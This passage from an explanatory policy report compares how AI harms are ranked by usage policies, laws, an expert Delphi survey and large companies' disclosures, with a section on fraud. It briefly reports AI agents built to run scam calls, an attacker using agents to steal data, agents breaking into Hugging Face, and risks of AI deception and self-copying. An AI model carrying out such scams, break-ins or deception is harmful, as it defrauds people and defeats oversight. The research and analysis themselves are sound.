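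The criminals are far more concentrated than their victims. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in four countries, and one division in Myanmar had about 300 staff. If losses were counted by syndicate instead of by victim, a few syndicates might pass the threshold in a year. Small losses per victim are a good reason to treat each case as an ordinary crime, but not to treat the whole industry that way.

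A better argument is that existing refund rules and advertising duties apply whatever tool the scammer used. Testing a model before release would add little, because romance scammers want a model that is good at friendly conversation, and so do ordinary users. The law is weaker at catching criminals. More than two-thirds of British fraud cases have an international element, and Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams are ever caught. AI companies could help more by investigating suspicious accounts and passing on what they find than by holding back models.

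The evidence is strongest for the third reason, that AI is only one tool among several. Fraud already made up 31% of surveyed crime in England and Wales in 2016, years before ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the scammers it banned mostly added AI to methods they already had. In one romance scam, targeted advertisements seem to have been a main source of victims, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). But bank and credit account fraud rose by 36% between 2023 and 2025, as chatbots spread. The Home Office says it does not know what is driving fraud that victims never authorise, so AI could be part of the cause.

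### If agents ran the whole scam

The case for ranking fraud higher depends on AI agents that could run an entire scam. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of staff in the Myanmar division worked on the early stages, finding victims and winning their trust, nearly always by text and from a script. Because this work takes so much labour, the groups drop people who seem to have little money.

Cheap AI agents could make it profitable for scammers to target people with small savings. Suppose a group spends $200 on labour for weeks of conversation with each target, and one target in 50 pays. The group must then take an average of $10,000 from each victim who pays to cover its labour costs. If an agent did the same work for $5, that figure would fall to $250. Agents would also reduce the demand for trafficked workers, but the police would have fewer scam compounds to raid.

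The parts of such a system exist. Researchers have built agents that carry out entire scam calls in a synthetic voice, remembering what the victim said and adapting to it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that one of them, ViKing, got people to give up sensitive information at substantial rates in experiments. In data theft, criminals have gone beyond experiments. Anthropic describes an attacker who used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing data from about 200 customers of one software company.

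There is less evidence of automation in real scams. None of the insiders described an agent that handled all of the trust-building, let alone a whole scam. They named cost as the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. That was in 2024 and 2025, and AI prices have been falling. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists other limits: unconvincing personas, slow replies, and access to the phone lines and accounts needed to reach victims.

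The insiders also reported that senior staff always take over to extract the money, because a mistake at that stage would waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue. If they are right, the theft would probably fall outside California's and New York's definitions even if an agent did most of the work of the scam, because a human would be overseeing the theft.

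## How the priorities compare when they are counted

A harm's rank depends on who made the list and how they counted. Fraud ranks low in the rules for frontier models, but it is the third most common AI risk that the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledge. Researchers have counted the harms that laws and usage policies name, those that experts expect to be worst, and those that large companies acknowledge.

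### The harms that rules name

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* covers eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and mainland China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers on what customers may not do. A team mostly from American universities read every line by hand and made an entry for each harm a document named, which gave 314 entries in 45 categories.

Four categories appeared in every company's policies: privacy violations, misuse of sensitive personal data, harassment, and crime in general. Nearly all the policies also covered child sexual abuse, the celebration of suffering, and sexual content made for money. Biological weapons and cyberattacks were not among these seven, although companies put them first in their safety frameworks. The researchers counted only rules that forbid customers to do something, because these are easiest to compare with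 legal bans. They left out the frameworks, so their count doesn't show what would make a company delay a model.

Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically covered non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI covered attempts to keep people from voting. No company forbade uses of AI that disempower workers, a harm that President Biden's 2023 order covered.

"Fraudulent schemes" appeared only in the policies of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu. Western companies may still have covered fraud, because the list has a separate "fraud" category, which was not among the seven rarest. In a chart in *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a safety test built on the same categories, "fraudulent schemes" is a small category with two entries.

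The number of entries is also a poor guide to importance. The researchers combined each kind of discrimination with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race or caste, which produced 60 entries. The same method produced 72 entries for privacy. Discrimination and privacy account for 132 of the 314 entries, or 42%, largely because of how the researchers built the list.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the 45 categories with three leading safety tests of the time. HarmBench, which concentrated on catastrophic risks, covered 12 of the categories, and the broadest test covered 32. None of the three covered non-consensual nudity or discrimination against protected groups. Most companies' specific rules also left out non-consensual nudity in 2024, before the Grok scandal at the end of 2025.

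### How much of this the law requires

The researchers found 23 of the 45 categories in the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Many of these were in recitals, the non-binding introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. The AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven categories.

Chinese rules and company policies matched more closely. The Interim Measures on generative AI covered 20 categories, and DeepSeek and Baidu each covered more than 90% of them. The main categories the companies left out were unsafe operation of autonomous systems and advice in regulated fields such as medicine. Both companies' terms made users responsible for relying on the service.

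*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* reports that the EU, the United States and China shared seven risk categories, but it names ten: automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation, advice in regulated fields, unfair market practices, misrepresentation, violations of specific rights, privacy violations, sensitive data, discrimination, and other crime. The list does not include weapons or sexual images.

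That common ground has since shrunk. Biden's order, the only American document in the count, is no longer in force, and the main federal documents of 2026 leave out discrimination and most privacy harms. The EU has instead added the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to address four risks, and banned nudification, which only one developer's policy specifically covered in 2024.

A newer count, reported in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), includes far more documents. Researchers at MIT and CSET, the Georgetown research centre, used a language model to rate how well each of more than 1,000 AI laws, bills and standards from CSET's AGORA archive covered the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository.

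The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, reports that the best-covered risks included weaknesses in AI systems' security, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power, and environmental harm. "Security" here means protecting an AI system from attackers, not preventing people from using AI to attack others, so the result is not evidence that legislators put cyberattacks first.

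The classifier also ranked "governance failure" near the top. In notes to an earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the language model had misinterpreted this category and that its high rank was unusable. The model also tended to count a document as covering a risk when the document only used governance vocabulary. In the pilot, CSET and its partners compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A systematic check of the results was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative described its snapshot of 23 March 2026.

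Most of the documents are American, mainly federal, and many are proposals, so a failed bill in Congress counts as much as the AI Act. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what American legislators write about but a poor guide to what the world's laws require.

A policy can also cover a risk without including any means of enforcement. The essay *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored policies on each risk, and only 2% of the scores reached the level reserved for provisions with enforcement. Nearly all of those scores went to the EU's AI Act and its law on online platforms.

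### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates which harms would do the most damage, something a list of rules cannot show. It uses a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and can then change their own. The 272 participants came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries.

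In September 2025 the experts rated the repository's 24 risks and could explain their ratings. In October they saw how the others had answered and why, without names, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated the severity only of risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk's severity.

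For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The levels ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. Level 3, "substantial" harm, could mean up to 99 casualties. Level 5 meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

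Suppose an expert gives 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 40 to substantial, 20 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. The expected severity is then:

(0.10 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.40 × 3) + (0.20 × 4) + (0.10 × 5) = 3.0

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
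|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that an AI system can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack. These categories overlap, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race to build AI at the expense of safety. "False information" includes only errors that AI systems spread by accident, and deliberate propaganda has its own category.

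The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points, so the order within the top five means very little. The risks differ more in their chance of catastrophe, which is highest for dangerous capabilities and weapons, though their intervals still overlap with those of the other risks.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They thought that if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, all 24 would stay above 5% and five would stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

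### Are the experts' estimates too high?

If each of 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against that calculation because the catastrophes are probably linked. A race between companies, for example, does harm by making a dangerous model or a cyberattack more likely, so the same disaster could count under all three headings.

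The wording also sets a lower bar for a catastrophe than most people would expect. A million deaths qualify, but so does a $100 billion loss with no deaths. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to internet crime in 2025, a rate that would pass $100 billion in five years. AI accounts for only part of that, but an expert who added up years of ordinary scams might call them a catastrophe. They would not qualify under California's law, which counts losses from a single incident.

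The panel probably leaned towards worry as well. People who have spent years on a risk tend to take it seriously, and each expert rated only risks in their own field. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. Many panellists are also co-authors of the paper. In earlier research that Saeri and colleagues cite, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, although one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, not one million.

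The estimates are therefore weak evidence that AI has a one-in-five chance of killing a million people by 2030. They are more useful for comparing risks, because a general tendency to worry would raise all the scores. Even these comparisons need care, since different people rated different risks. The last round ended in November 2025, months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other real systems, so the estimates don't reflect how those events changed opinion.

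The researchers also showed all the experts all 24 risks and had them choose the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%. "Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer share basic facts because AI gives each of them different information. Competitive dynamics and accidental false information dropped out of the top five.

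If the experts had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. About twice that share picked the leading risk, which shows a real preference but is far from a consensus. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' concerns. Experts may see it as common and worrying but unlikely to kill a million people.

### What large companies admit to

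*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a second study using the same 24 risks, examined whether big companies publicly acknowledge the dangers that the experts described. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies on 15 December 2025 and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers collected each company's latest annual report and any public documents on AI policy or risk, 539 documents in all. Software searched for 165 terms, a language model labelled the matching passages, and a person checked every decision about whether a company had acknowledged a risk.

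Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate that 62% acknowledged none, with an interval of 54% to 70%.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies | What the category includes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | Unfair treatment or representation of groups |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Everything from malware to biological weapons |
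| Fraud and scams | 29% | Also plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating or sexual images |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | Leaks of personal data and guesses about private facts |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | Also surveillance and censorship |
| Toxic content | 9% | Extremism and child abuse material, but also swearing |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Abilities such as deception and self-copying |
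| AI misalignment | 2% | AI that acts against its designers' or users' goals |
| Power centralisation | 0% | Power and wealth in the hands of those who control AI |

The categories are too wide to rank some harms. A bank that warns investors about AI-written malware and a laboratory that warns about engineered viruses both count towards the 35%. Most of these companies probably meant cyberattacks, since few sell anything that could help make a virus. The 9% for toxic content doesn't show how many companies mentioned extremism or child abuse, and the 29% for fraud may include some that worried about fake nudes.

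OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because they were not listed on a stock exchange. The researchers also excluded the documents that developers publish with each model, which often contain the tests for biological, cyber and control risks. The results are therefore limited evidence about the companies closest to those dangers. But the sample did include 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, including Meta, Alibaba and Google's parent. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and two acknowledged misalignment.

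To see whether companies acknowledge the worst risks most often, Saeri and colleagues ranked 23 of the risks by how many companies mentioned them and by how severe the experts thought them. They left out AI welfare because the experts had not understood the question in the same way. A rank correlation then measures how well the two orders match. For lists without ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

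Here n is the number of risks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers got −0.16. With 23 risks, that means a risk's positions on the two lists typically differ by about ten places, compared with about nine for two random lists. These figures are approximate because several risks tied at zero.

The 95% interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28, because there are only 23 risks. Companies might neglect the most severe risks quite systematically or favour them slightly, but a strong match between their lists and the experts' list is unlikely. A repeat of the survey might also change the figure, because small differences in the experts' scores can move a risk several places, as the near-tie in their top five shows.

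Companies seem to notice the risks that threaten them directly. The experts rated how vulnerable each industry was to each risk on a five-point scale. Among the 100 largest companies, each extra point was associated with a 7.4-percentage-point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. But even when the experts rated an industry extremely vulnerable to a risk, its companies failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

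The study measures what companies say, so a company that doesn't mention a risk may still manage it well. The researchers emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections; 173 of the emails arrived, and 16 companies replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for both studies and reviewed their designs, though the researchers say it did not influence the results. Some of the MIT group's other funders are among the companies in the sample.

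### The rankings side by side

| What researchers counted | Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies of nine AI developers, 2024 | Privacy, harassment, crime in general, child sexual abuse | Harm to workers, non-consensual nudity, interference with voting |
| Harms named in EU, US and Chinese policies, 2024 | Ten shared categories, including privacy, discrimination and automated decisions | No ranking |
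| More than 1,000 governance documents, 2026 | Security of AI systems, reliability, privacy, transparency | AI welfare, interacting AI systems, devaluation of human work, power centralisation |
| 100 largest listed companies, early 2026 | Discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud | Power centralisation, competitive dynamics, loss of consensus reality, AI welfare |
| Experts on severity, late 2025 | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation | Overreliance on AI was 20th |
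| Experts' top concerns, late 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, disinformation | Competitive dynamics and accidental false information were outside the top five |

Weapons and cyberattacks are the most widely shared priority. They are near the top for the experts on both questions and for large companies, and they come first in nearly every safety framework. Their absence from the top of the two lists based on rules is weak evidence against this, because one list left out the frameworks and the other used American documents on every kind of AI, including the software that agencies buy. Both MIT studies put weapons and cyberattacks into one category, so they can't be used to decide whether biology or cyber should come first.

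The counts differ on child sexual abuse mostly because they draw on different kinds of documents. Almost every developer's usage policy banned it in 2024, yet only 9% of large companies acknowledged toxic content of any kind two years later. Usage policies list what customers may not do, while annual reports cover what could cost the company money, so a company can take child abuse very seriously and have no reason to mention it to shareholders. The choice of documents also explains part of the gap on dangerous capabilities, because the company study excluded the ones in which developers discuss them.

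Discrimination ranks first on the large companies' list, and all three jurisdictions named it in 2024, but most safety frameworks and the main American documents of 2026 leave it out. This is partly because companies use the frameworks to decide whether to release a model, and a biased hiring decision seldom amounts to a catastrophe. The omission is also deliberate, since the drafters of the EU's Code and the Trump administration both started from lists that included discrimination and removed it.

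The clearest real disagreement is over power centralisation. The experts, the governance mapping and the company study all used the same 24 risks, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain much of it. The experts ranked power centralisation fourth for severity and second among their concerns, yet it is among the least covered subjects in the governance documents, and none of the 200 companies acknowledged it. The category also includes unequal sharing of AI's benefits, which may have raised the experts' scores. But companies have little reason to describe their own growing power as a danger. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* similarly finds that companies' binding commitments never cover their own market concentration. Among the frontier rules, the EU's Code lists concentration of power only as an example of a risk companies may consider, and the California and New York definitions leave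 it out.

The disagreement over disinformation is milder. The experts ranked it third among their concerns, 12% of large companies acknowledged it, and OpenAI names manipulation but sets no level at which it would delay a release. The experts' and OpenAI's answers are compatible, because the experts were choosing what worried them, while OpenAI was asking whether a harm could kill thousands.

These six counts are also less independent than they look in the table, because the MIT group built the list of 24 risks, surveyed the experts, studied the companies and helped to map the documents. Its decisions to count "competitive dynamics" as a risk and to combine biological weapons with malware affect all of its results in the same way.

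### Would a standard report help?

Saeri and colleagues want large companies to report on AI risks in a common form. Every large company would cover a short list of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. It would also cover the risks its industry is vulnerable to, such as fraud for banks, and the risks its role makes it responsible for. It would have to link each safeguard to the risk it addresses. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some safeguard, but they rarely named the risk it was for.

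The researchers take climate reporting as their model. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. AI risks would be harder to report well because they have no common unit like tonnes of emissions, and a company can acknowledge misalignment in one sentence without changing anything. A standard list of risks would still make it harder to leave out an awkward subject such as concentration of power, because readers would notice the blank entry.

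The closest thing to such a form is the voluntary reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in February 2025. Twenty-four organisations took part in the first round, and reviewers found their answers hard to compare or verify. A second version, from May 2026, replaced open questions with structured ones, but a company can still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.
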